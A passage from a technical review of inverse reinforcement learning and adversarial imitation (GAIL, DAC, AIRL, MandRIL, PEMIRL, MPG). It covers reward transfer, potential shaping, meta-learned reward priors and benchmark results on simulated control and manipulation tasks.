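If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, so the discriminator gives every action the same reward and a new policy would learn nothing from it. The demonstrator's density is p = q·D/(1 − D), so recovering it from D requires the policy's density q, which GAIL's discriminator does not contain. In practice training stops short of a perfect match, but the discriminator then mostly reflects how the last policy differed from the expert. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator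 Ensemble* (2022) gives this dependence on the policy as one of two reasons why such rewards fail when reused; the other is their dependence on the dynamics. This is a limitation only for people who want a reward, since GAIL discards the discriminator after training.

### Few demonstrations and millions of steps

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using policies they had trained on the true cost function as experts. The table shows results for six of the tasks, each with the smallest set of demonstrations tested. Higher scores are better. Environment steps are the number of training iterations multiplied by the steps in each iteration.

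| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 25 million |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 25 million |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 75 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 | 10 million |

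Each demonstration had only about 50 state-action pairs. On the half-cheetah task, GAIL matched the expert with 200 of these pairs and 25 million steps of practice. On Reacher, a simple task of moving an arm to a target, behavioral cloning did much better than GAIL, which scored below a random policy's −43.2.

The comparison favours GAIL because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each recording to make the task harder. This removes most of behaviour cloning's training data, while GAIL can make up for the loss with practice. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete.

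Ho and Ermon acknowledged that GAIL needed about as many environment steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts on the true cost, so the demonstrations replaced a hand-written cost without reducing the number of steps. At the PR2's rate of 20 steps per second, 25 million steps would take more than 14 days of continuous running. Guided cost learning used 90 trials, or 9,000 steps, to learn to place the plate. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Ho and Ermon also expected GAIL to need more steps than guided cost learning, because GAIL does not model the robot's dynamics.

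### Discriminator-Actor-Critic

GAIL uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) stores all past steps and trains both the discriminator and the policy on random samples from this store. It trains the policy with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by earlier policies. Kostrikov and colleagues report that this cut the number of environment steps by an average factor of 10. With four demonstrations, DAC did better than GAIL on every task within the first million steps. A million steps would still take about 14 hours on the PR2.

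Strictly, the discriminator should compare the expert with the current policy, so samples from earlier policies need importance weights. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the densities are hard to estimate, and found that the method still worked well. But the results of the point-mass experiment were distorted without weights, which is a reason for caution about the reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that the formula for turning D into a reward can matter as much as what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and the reward after an episode ends is usually treated as zero. The agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the demonstrations contain. The alternative reward, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode quickly.

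Their example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent that takes a detour, going back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing, makes four moves instead of two. The best discriminator for comparing these two behaviours outputs 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. With natural logarithms, GAIL's rewards for the three moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 in total and the detour earns 2.44, even though the discriminator correctly gives the backward move no reward.

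Another test used an untrained discriminator. It output 0.5 for everything, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for every step it survived. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling over, the agent scored around 1,000 without using any demonstrations. This was about a third of the expert's score and better than behaviour cloning. A policy's success on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the method has learned a good reward.

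The bias hurts when the task is to finish quickly. GAIL's reward failed completely in a test with a simulated Kuka robot arm, where people wearing a virtual-reality headset gave 600 demonstrations of tasks such as reaching one of three blocks in as few steps as possible.

To address this, DAC adds an extra state after the end of every episode and lets the discriminator learn that state's reward as it would for any other state. If the demonstrators finish quickly, the end state is common in their data, so reaching it earns a high reward. With this change, DAC learned the Kuka tasks from the same human demonstrations.

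### Potential shaping and a reward that fails under new dynamics

A discriminator that includes the policy's density does leave something usable behind. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first built the trajectory version that Finn and colleagues had described. It worked badly, scoring 461 on a simulated ant where GAIL scored 1,359, because a discriminator that judges whole trajectories easily overfits. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore applied the same formula to single steps:

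D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f(s, a)) to equal the expert's probability of taking action a in state s. In the braking example, f for braking settles at log 0.6, even though D no longer distinguishes the two drivers.

The function f is the expert's advantage function, which is the value of taking an action in a state minus the value of the state itself. Those values depend on where each action led in the training environment, so a new policy trained on f learns only to repeat the expert's choices.

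Potential shaping explains what can go wrong. A shaped reward adds a term to the true one:

R′ = R(s, a) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, gives a number to each state. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so shaping changes the total of every trajectory from that state equally. Gleave and Toyer conclude that IRL can ignore differences of this kind because they never change the optimal policy. This holds as long as the reward uses the state that the agent actually reaches. A reward that depends only on the current state and action has the old destination built in.

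Suppose an agent starts in a room with a potential of 0. Going left leads to a corridor with a potential of 2, and going right does nothing. Going forward from the corridor leads to the goal, which has a potential of 0, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 for going left and 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 for the step to the goal. The route's discounted return is 1.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 9, the same as its return under the true reward, 0.9 × 10, so the shaped reward is also a good explanation of an expert who goes left.

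Now someone rebuilds the room so that going left does nothing and going right leads to the corridor. The reward for "left" is still 1.8, because it depends on the action and not the destination. An agent that keeps choosing left gets 1.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18. Going right and then forward gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent therefore stays in the room and never reaches the goal, although the true total is 0 for staying and 9 for going to the goal. If the reward had used the potential of the state the agent reached, left would now give 0 and right would give 1.8, and the agent would have gone to the goal.

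### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to separate the two parts. The discriminator keeps the same form, but f is now

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

with g and h as separate functions that train together. The function h can absorb the shaping. After training, the user discards h and trains new policies on g, which sees neither the action nor the next state and so cannot store where an action used to lead.

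In a deterministic environment, if the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γ·V(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's value function. This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V is a solution. For this solution to be unique, apart from added constants, AIRL needs chains of links to connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

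A piece that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step breaks this condition, because it always alternates between black and white squares. AIRL could add one constant to g on the black squares and a different one on the white squares, and h could cancel the difference. In a new version of the game where the piece may stand still, it might stay on the colour with the higher reward. If the piece could stand still during training, the two colours would be linked and the problem would disappear. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the linking condition with one on the rank of the transition matrix, for discount factors close to 1.

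The guarantee also assumes that the expert fits the maximum-entropy model and that training reaches the optimum. The most restrictive assumption is probably that the true reward depends only on the state. This rules out, for instance, a penalty on effort like the one in the PR2's cost function.

Fu and colleagues argue that a reward must depend on the state alone to work under all dynamics. Their proof uses a reward that depends on the action, like the one for going left. Shaping that uses the actual next state is an exception, since it cancels under any dynamics.

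### The maze and the disabled ant

In a first test with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. After the transition probabilities changed, a new policy trained on this reward was optimal, while one trained on a state-action reward did little better than chance.

The researchers then used two continuous tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right of it in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and for the test the researchers disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs. Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)* and *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)* list the scores in full.

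| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL reward from states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy, AIRL reward from states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy, trajectory version, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| New policy, trajectory version, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
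| GAIL's policy without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward sent the agent along its old route, which the wall now blocked. The disabled ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, a gait it had never seen, but it scored only 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward. These results support the claim of near-optimal behaviour for the maze but not for the ant.

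The comparison between the two AIRL rewards is the most informative, because both agents could train in the new environment and only the form of the reward differed. GAIL's policy was not retrained there, so its low score is weak evidence about adversarial training. The score mainly confirms that a policy learned for four working legs does not work with two.

Two details in the appendix limit the result further. In the continuous tasks, g was linear and only h was a neural network, so the reward that transferred was closer to the weighted sums of 2004 than to the network on the PR2. Fu and colleagues also found that rewards from the end of training were hard to optimise from scratch, because the reward fits the current policy's behaviour and can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

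Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the setting stays the same. With 50 demonstrations of the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811.

### Later tests of transfer

For some years the evidence for transfer came mostly from these two tasks. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which retrained policies in the same environments, described AIRL as the only IRL method its researchers knew of that had shown a useful transferred reward in continuous control. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that AIRL has its own bias towards ending episodes, because the discriminator can easily recognise the agent early in training, which makes most rewards negative.

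Later work found that AIRL's success also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with an entropy bonus, helps AIRL imitate the expert but prevents it from recovering a transferable reward. The paper recommends learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and using SAC only to train the new policy.

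AIRL can also fail in mazes. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* lists normalised transfer scores from May 2026 of 6 for AIRL, 29 for the method NEAR and 96 for the method TRIRL. The maze and implementation may differ from those used in 2017, but the low score suggests that AIRL's near-perfect result that year was not robust.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) ran a more detailed test on Arctic shipping routes. It froze the learned rewards and trained PPO agents on them from scratch. With AIRL's reward, the agents reached goals outside the training set in 59.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 8.9 per cent for random actions. The reward from PEMIRL, a method that also infers a hidden context behind each demonstration, did about as well at 59.2 per cent, but the policy trained along with it succeeded only 4.2 per cent of the time. The almond experiment found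 the reverse, so a policy's score is an unreliable guide to its reward in either direction.

One of the rewards in the Arctic study failed in much the same way as the shaped reward in the rebuilt room. With more training, the agents' success rate rose to 38.5 per cent and then fell to 17.5 per cent as they learned to stay in areas of high reward instead of sailing to the goal. The best transfer, 80.9 per cent, came from a reward that depended only on the state, which supports the main idea behind AIRL.

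*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) tests transfer less strictly. It trained policies on its learned rewards for a maze and a simulated kitchen, with competitive results. For two harder manipulation tasks, it checked only whether the reward scored good trajectories above bad ones. A reward can pass that check and still have a loophole that appears in neither the good nor the bad trajectories, such as standing still and collecting 1.8 forever.

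Other researchers have tried to make better use of the environments. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for taking the target environment into account while fitting the reward, not only when transferring it afterwards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) collect demonstrations under several dynamics. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough reward, then collects demonstrations in whichever environment would reduce uncertainty most. They report that this greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward, though an expert has to be available in every environment.

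Changed dynamics also cause trouble by taking the agent to states that the demonstrations did not cover. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this in a simulated recommender system by increasingly withholding each task's favoured genre. The simulator was small enough to compute the best policy for each learned reward exactly, so poor policy training could not explain a low score. The scores of two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of its time that the new policy spent in states that its task's demonstrations did not cover. The score of LowRank, the paper's method for learning the rewards of many tasks together, showed no clear decline.

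## Learning a prior from other tasks: navigation from five demonstrations

Most of the methods described so far learn the reward for one task at a time. When there were few demonstrations, researchers had to supply the missing knowledge themselves, through features, kernels, regularisers or a known target position. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) tried to learn this knowledge from demonstrations of other tasks instead.

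The method, Meta Reward and Intention Learning (MandRIL), looks for initial network weights from which a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations lead to a good reward. This is a form of meta-learning, which uses experience of many tasks to reduce the data needed for the next one. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced the general technique, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017, and MandRIL applies it to IRL.

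### The inner and outer losses

MandRIL divides the demonstrations of each training task i into two sets. The inner loss Lᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the first set under the maximum-entropy model. A gradient step on this loss, starting from the shared weights θ, gives the weights for that task:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α · ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where α is the step size. The outer loss Mᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the second set, measured at the adapted weights. Training minimises its sum over all tasks:

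Σ Mᵢ(θ′ᵢ) = Σ Mᵢ(θ − α · ∇Lᵢ(θ))

The step doesn't use the second set, so the outer loss is low only if what the network learns from the first set also holds for other demonstrations of the task. The initial weights don't have to give a good reward for any task by themselves.

The outer loss depends on θ in two ways, because θ is the starting point of the step and also determines its direction and length. By the chain rule, the outer gradient is

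Σ (I − α · Hᵢ) · ∇Mᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the inner loss. The inner gradient comes from the difference between expected and demonstrated visits, so computing Hᵢ requires working out how the expected visits change when the reward changes. The calculation therefore has to go back through the planner. Raising the reward in one corridor increases the visits there and reduces the visits to other corridors. The formula that Xu and colleagues derive keeps only the effect of each state-action pair's reward on visits to that same pair, which leaves out such diversions.

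A small example shows why the second derivatives matter. Suppose the reward has a single weight, the step size is 0.1, and both sets of demonstrations within each task give the same loss. The loss is ½θ² for task A and 4.5(θ − 10)² for task B, so the best weights are 0 and 10. One step covers a tenth of the distance to the best weight for A and nine-tenths for B. The table compares three ways of choosing the initial weight.

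| What the choice minimises | Initial weight | Loss on A after one step | Loss on B after one step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the step | 9 | 32.81 | 0.05 | 32.85 |
| Loss after the step, ignoring Hᵢ in the gradient | 5 | 10.13 | 1.13 | 11.25 |
| Loss after the step, with the full gradient | 1 | 0.41 | 3.65 | 4.05 |

The first row is ordinary pretraining, which finds the weight with the lowest average loss over all tasks. The weight ends up near 10 because errors on B add a lot to the loss, even though a single step would correct most of them. The full gradient includes the effect of that step and puts the weight near 0, because progress on A is slow.

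### In what sense the initial weights are a prior

A few small steps can't take the weights far, so the adapted weights stay close to θ, much as they would with a penalty on the distance from θ. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that for linear regression with squared error the two are exactly equivalent. With one weight and a loss of ½h(θ′ − c)², k gradient steps from θ give the same answer as minimising

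½h(θ′ − c)² + (θ′ − θ)² / 2q, with q = [(1 − αh)⁻ᵏ − 1] / h

The answer is the most probable weight under a Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance q. If h is 1 and α is 0.1, the variance is 0.11 for one step, 1.87 for ten steps and 7.23 for twenty, so more steps weaken the prior. In the example with three paths, a penalty on squared weights pulled the weights towards zero, whereas MandRIL pulls them towards values learned from other tasks.

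This is only an approximation for MandRIL because the IRL loss is not quadratic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is coarse with a deep network and that the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones. The variance q also depends on h, the curvature of the new task's loss, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before the new task is known. MandRIL also returns a single reward rather than the range of plausible rewards that a fully Bayesian method would return.

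Xu and colleagues found that performance on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 inner steps, even when they had trained the initial weights for only one. By the same reasoning, the prior that worked best was weaker than the one training had optimised.

### SpriteWorld

The first experiment used SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks on a 20 by 20 grid with graphics from the game StarCraft. Each task has three objects, or sprites, on randomly generated terrain. One is the goal and the other two are obstacles. The reward is −8 for entering an obstacle, −2 for a grass tile and −1 for a dirt tile. A convolutional network has to compute the reward of every cell from an 80 by 80 pixel colour image.

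Xu and colleagues trained MandRIL on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 32 new ones. For each new task, they adapted the network to one or more demonstrations in one layout. They then rearranged the objects, generated a policy for the learned reward in the new layout, and measured the expected value difference. This is a good test of whether the network has learned which object is the goal, because a network that has only memorised the demonstrated route will fail.

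MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while the other methods overfitted until they had at least ten. The best of the others was the same network trained from random weights, which matched MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations. Two other meta-learning methods, which gave the demonstrations to the network as an extra input and took no gradient steps, did well on the demonstrated layout but poorly on the new one.

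In a second test, the new tasks used five sprites that had not appeared in training, and MandRIL again did better than the alternatives. It had evidently learned something more general than the appearance of particular sprites, although the new sprites came from the same game and the penalties for obstacles and terrain were the same.

Training from scratch needed 20 demonstrations, which is few compared with the data used to train MandRIL. For each of the 1,000 training tasks, Xu and colleagues computed the expert's visitation counts directly from the true costs, which is equivalent to having unlimited demonstrations of the task. MandRIL saves demonstrations only if someone needs rewards for many new tasks or already has data from old ones.

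### Five demonstrations in a simulated house

The second experiment took place in furnished houses from SUNCG, a collection of simulated indoor scenes. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach an object or a room. In a pick-and-place task, it had to find an object, pick it up and take it somewhere else. The agent saw four images, one for each direction.

Of the 1,413 tasks, Xu and colleagues used 1,004 for training and 236 to test new combinations of objects and places in the same houses. The other 173 were test tasks in houses that had not appeared in training. Each method received five demonstrations per test task. The agent took 30 random steps before each run, so it could not succeed just by repeating a demonstrated route. The researchers don't describe moving the furniture, which makes this a milder test of the reward than SpriteWorld.

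The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Known houses: all | Known houses: pick-and-place | Known houses: navigation | New houses: all | New houses: pick-and-place | New houses: navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4.3 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL after ordinary pretraining | 60.8 | 37.3 | 83.7 | 73.3 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
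| IRL from scratch | 65.4 | 42.4 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 20.7 | 6.0 | 35.3 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 77.3 | 52.3 | 90.7 | 82.6 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL's overall scores of 77.3 per cent in known houses and 82.6 per cent in new ones don't fit the rest of the table. The overall scores in the other rows imply that pick-and-place tasks made up about half the tasks in known houses and about a third of those in new houses. With those proportions, MandRIL's separate scores for pick-and-place and navigation give overall scores of about 72 and 80 per cent. Its advantage over training from scratch would then be about 6 points instead of 12 in known houses, and about 3 instead of 6 in new ones. The separate scores are therefore a better guide, and they show a gain of 8 to 10 points on pick-and-place tasks and 1 to 3 points on navigation.

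MandRIL's score depended mostly on adaptation. Before adaptation, the network solved only about a fifth of the tasks in known houses, and its reward did not reflect the two stages of a pick-and-place task. The initial weights are useful because the outer loss trains them to be easy to adapt.

The large gap between MandRIL and behaviour cloning is weaker evidence for MandRIL than it looks, because all the IRL methods had a planner that knew the house's dynamics and behaviour cloning did not. DAgger, a variant of behaviour cloning that also asks the expert what to do in states the learner reaches, solved only 7.5 and 11.8 per cent of the tasks with the same small amount of data. The table doesn't include a policy trained on the other 1,004 tasks and then adapted, which would have shown how much the reward itself contributed.

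The planner is also why IRL from scratch did so well with five demonstrations. To compute the expected visits, it needs a reward for every position and direction in the house, so the network processes every view, about 2,258 images on average. Each image provides a training signal based on whether the current reward leads to too many or too few visits to that position and direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that this variety of images is often enough to learn good visual features. The network did not have to learn to recognise objects, since the simulator had already labelled each part of the image with one of 61 classes.

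A robot entering an unfamiliar house would lack a map, a way to predict the results of its actions, a view from every position, and a reliable object detector, and it would need all of them before it could use the five demonstrations. It would also need the 1,004 earlier tasks, which would add 5,020 demonstrations at five per task.

### Why ordinary pretraining hurt

In both experiments, ordinary pretraining on all the tasks did worse than starting from random weights, even though it used the same data as MandRIL. Xu and colleagues explain that pretraining does not optimise for performance after adaptation. In the two-task example, an initial weight of 0 gives a total loss of 4.5 after one step, far lower than the 32.85 from pretraining. Pretraining can therefore leave the weights where a few steps don't lead to a good reward.

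The tasks also conflict, because an object in SpriteWorld is the goal in about a third of the tasks that include it and an obstacle in the rest. A single reward for all the tasks has to average these roles, probably by treating every object as something to avoid. A few demonstrations of a new task must then reverse this for the goal object. Pretraining on a single task, which involves no averaging across tasks, did about as well as random weights. This suggests that the averaging caused the harm, although the experiment does not isolate its effect.

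The result may not apply to pretraining in general. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that multi-task pretraining followed by fine-tuning does at least as well as meta-learning when the new tasks differ substantially from the old ones. *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) also found that multi-task pretraining had an advantage in simulated walking and running tasks. Both papers studied policies rather than rewards, but their findings are a reason to keep pretraining as a baseline.

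### Inferring the task from one demonstration

MandRIL's planner needs known dynamics and a countable set of states. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) removed both requirements by building on adversarial IRL. Its method, PEMIRL, uses one reward network for all the tasks, with an extra input m, a short list of numbers that describes the task. In a maze, m could represent the position of the goal. Nobody has to label the training demonstrations or sort them by task, because an inference network estimates m from each demonstration.

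During training, the algorithm estimates m for a batch of demonstrations and runs the policy with those values. The discriminator then compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, as in AIRL, but with m as an additional input. This alone would not be enough, because the reward network could ignore m and learn an average of all the tasks. PEMIRL therefore also maximises

E[log q(m|τ)]

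where τ is a trajectory generated for task m, and q(m|τ) is the probability that the inference network assigns to m after processing τ. The term is large only if different values of m lead to recognisably different behaviour. Without it, the score in one maze test fell from −14.13 to −39.24.

For a new task, the inference network estimates m from a single demonstration. The reward network's weights stay fixed, and a new policy can train on the resulting reward. As in AIRL, one part of the reward function absorbs the shaping and the other depends only on the state, plus m in this case.

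Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated settings. In three of them (a maze, a sweeping task and a robot arm pushing a mug), the goal's position varied, with 100 goals for training and 30 for testing. They also repeated Fu and colleagues' transfer tests by moving the maze's barrier and disabling two of a simulated ant's legs after the demonstration. Higher scores are better.

| | Original maze | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
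|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that imitates one demonstration, no reward | −6.68 | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| PEMIRL's policy without retraining | −7.37 | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | No result given | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | No result given | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.21 | −5.37 | 331.17 |

In the original maze, learning a reward worked no better than imitation. After the barrier moved, only a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward reached the goal. AIRL trained on the demonstrations from all the tasks together, without m, and learned an average reward, much as ordinary pretraining does.

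The result for the ant is weaker. The new policy reached 46 per cent of the expert's score. There were also only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, so the demonstration just had to show which of them was meant.

PEMIRL also required about 32 million simulated steps of training on the maze. Each new policy for the altered maze took another 5.4 million, compared with 4 million for a policy trained on the true reward. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, note that meta-IRL typically requires access to the training tasks' environments as well as the demonstrations. In their tests, PEMIRL's average success rate was 11.0 per cent, which they attribute to the resources that meta-training requires within a fixed budget.

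*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) describes a similar method that needs fewer environment steps because it reuses past ones, as Discriminator-Actor-Critic does. The discriminator learns to summarise one or more demonstrations, and the policy takes this summary as an input. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to match the speed shown in the demonstrations, which ranged from 0.05 to 2.95. With four demonstrations for each training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while a meta-learned version of behaviour cloning missed it by 0.93. With 64 complete demonstrations per task, behaviour cloning still missed by 0.34.

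SMILe uses the discriminator only to train the policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that such adversarial methods recover a policy and are more accurately called imitation learning. SMILe's results therefore show that demonstrations of other tasks can help a policy adapt, but not that they produce a reusable reward.

| | Demonstrations of the new task | Earlier tasks | What else the method relied on |
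|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL, houses | 5 | 1,004 | Known dynamics; every view of the house, with objects labelled |
| PEMIRL, maze | 1 | 100 | 32 million steps of practice on earlier tasks; 5.4 million for a new policy after the barrier moved |
| SMILe, ant running to a target | 1 | 32, with 4 to 64 demonstrations each | Practice on the earlier tasks |

### When the new task is unlike the old ones

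All three methods assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Later work such as *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) keeps this assumption. The 2025 paper extends the approach to large populations of interacting agents. *InterReal* (2026), which learns rewards for handling objects, also states the assumption as a premise of meta-learning.

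The test tasks in these experiments mostly fit this assumption well. SMILe trained its cheetah at speeds from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and tested it at speeds halfway between them. The ant's test targets likewise lay between training targets on the same circle. PEMIRL's new goals were in the same maze as the old ones. MandRIL's test was harder because it used unfamiliar sprites and houses, but the kinds of task were the same as in training.

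A prior learned from SpriteWorld's training tasks could mislead on a task outside their distribution. Dirt had a higher reward than grass in every training task, so the initial weights could favour dirt before any demonstration of the new task. Suppose a single weight represents this preference and starts at +1, but the new demonstrator prefers grass, so the correct value is −1. If each gradient step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, the weight is 0.8 after one step, 0.06 after six, and negative only after seven. More steps would correct the preference, but they would also weaken the prior in general and make overfitting to the few demonstrations more likely.

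If the demonstrations never involve a choice between dirt and grass, they don't change this weight. The learned reward then includes a preference for dirt that comes entirely from other people's demonstrations. On a map where the choice arises, a new policy would favor dirt.

PEMIRL is less able to correct such an error, because a demonstration can change only m. If the network has learned only rewards for reaching a position in a maze, and the new demonstrator is trying to avoid something, the inference network will still return a value of m, and the reward will probably describe a goal near where the demonstration ended. Further demonstrations can improve the estimate of m, but they can't add a kind of reward the network hasn't learned.

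One could check the adapted reward by holding back a demonstration and seeing whether the reward makes it likely. This removes a fifth of the data when there are five demonstrations and is impossible when there is only one. The check would also miss the mistaken preference for dirt if the held-back demonstration did not involve that choice either.

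## Manipulation from few demonstrations in 2026

Meta-learned rewards reduce the demonstrations needed for a new task, but PEMIRL had to run trials in the environment of every training task. For a robot, recordings of other tasks are much easier to obtain than the rooms and objects that appear in them. Liu and Zhang's method, Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG), therefore learns from demonstrations of related tasks but runs trials only on the new one. The objects, the table and the arm start in different positions on each attempt, so a few demonstrations cover only a small part of the situations the robot will encounter.

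### How MPG computes its reward

MPG's reward adds a discriminator to an estimate of how far the agent has strayed from expert behaviour. The discriminator d(τ, s, a) receives a whole demonstration τ together with one state and action. It estimates the probability that this step came from an expert doing the task shown in τ. The loss is

L = E_same[log(1 − d)] + E_other[log d] + E_π[log d]

E_same pairs demonstrations with expert steps from the same task, E_other with expert steps from other tasks, and E_π with the agent's own steps. Lowering the loss raises d for expert steps that match the demonstration and lowers d for all other steps. As printed, the formula has no minimum, because each logarithm can fall to minus infinity. Liu and Zhang describe it as a binary classification loss, which normally uses −log d for matching pairs and −log(1 − d) for the others, so their code probably uses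 those terms.

Far from anything an expert did, d is close to zero whatever the agent does, so it gives no direction. The proximity function p(s) fills this gap by estimating how many steps the agent needs to get back to a state that an expert visited. Despite its name, it is higher for states that are farther away. Training solves

maximise E[p(sₜ)] subject to p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ and p(s_E) = 0

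where s_E is any expert state and ζ, set to 0.001, is the cost of one step. Maximising pushes p up everywhere, and the constraints hold it down. Suppose the agent has once moved from state A to state B and from there to a demonstrated state. Then p(B) can be at most 0.001 and p(A) at most 0.002. A longer route from A that takes five steps would allow 0.005, but the tighter limit still applies, so p settles at the length of the shortest known route. In practice, MPG replaces the strict constraints with penalties:

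maximise E[p(sₜ) − α·max(0, p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁) − ζ)] − β·E|p(s_E)|

with α = 100 and β = 5. The complete reward is

R = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ·[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)]

With λ at 100, each step back towards the demonstrations adds 0.1 to the reward, and each step away subtracts 0.1. Without discounting, this part of the reward is potential shaping with −λp as the potential, so an agent that moves away and returns gains nothing overall. The proximity term therefore helps the agent find the behaviour that the discriminator rewards.

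The discriminator also affects p directly. When d exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, MPG adds the agent's current state to the list of expert states. This makes a handful of demonstrations cover more of the scene, but it also lets the discriminator's mistakes spread to the proximity function.

### Nine simulated tasks

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, on block stacking, and on seven tasks from FactorWorld, a set of simulated manipulation problems such as opening a drawer or unlocking a door. For the main results, MPG had 2 demonstrations of the target task in the maze, 25 for block stacking, and between 2 and 25 for each FactorWorld task, including 5 for opening the drawer and 10 for pressing a button behind a wall. It also had 200 demonstrations of each related task, totaling 600 for the maze, 600 for block stacking and 2,000 for FactorWorld.

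The table gives the average success rate over all nine tasks.

| Method | How it used the other tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | To train the discriminator | 81.2% |
| Demonstration-conditioned behaviour cloning | To pretrain the policy | 40.7% |
| GAIL | As extra examples of wrong behaviour | 35.9% |
| Multi-task AIRL | To train a discriminator like MPG's | 26.1% |
| GoalPro, a reward for approaching the goal | Not used | 19.0% |
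| DVD, a discriminator frozen before practice | To train the discriminator | 14.6% |
| SQIL, a reward of 1 for demonstrated steps | As steps with a reward of 0 | 14.4% |
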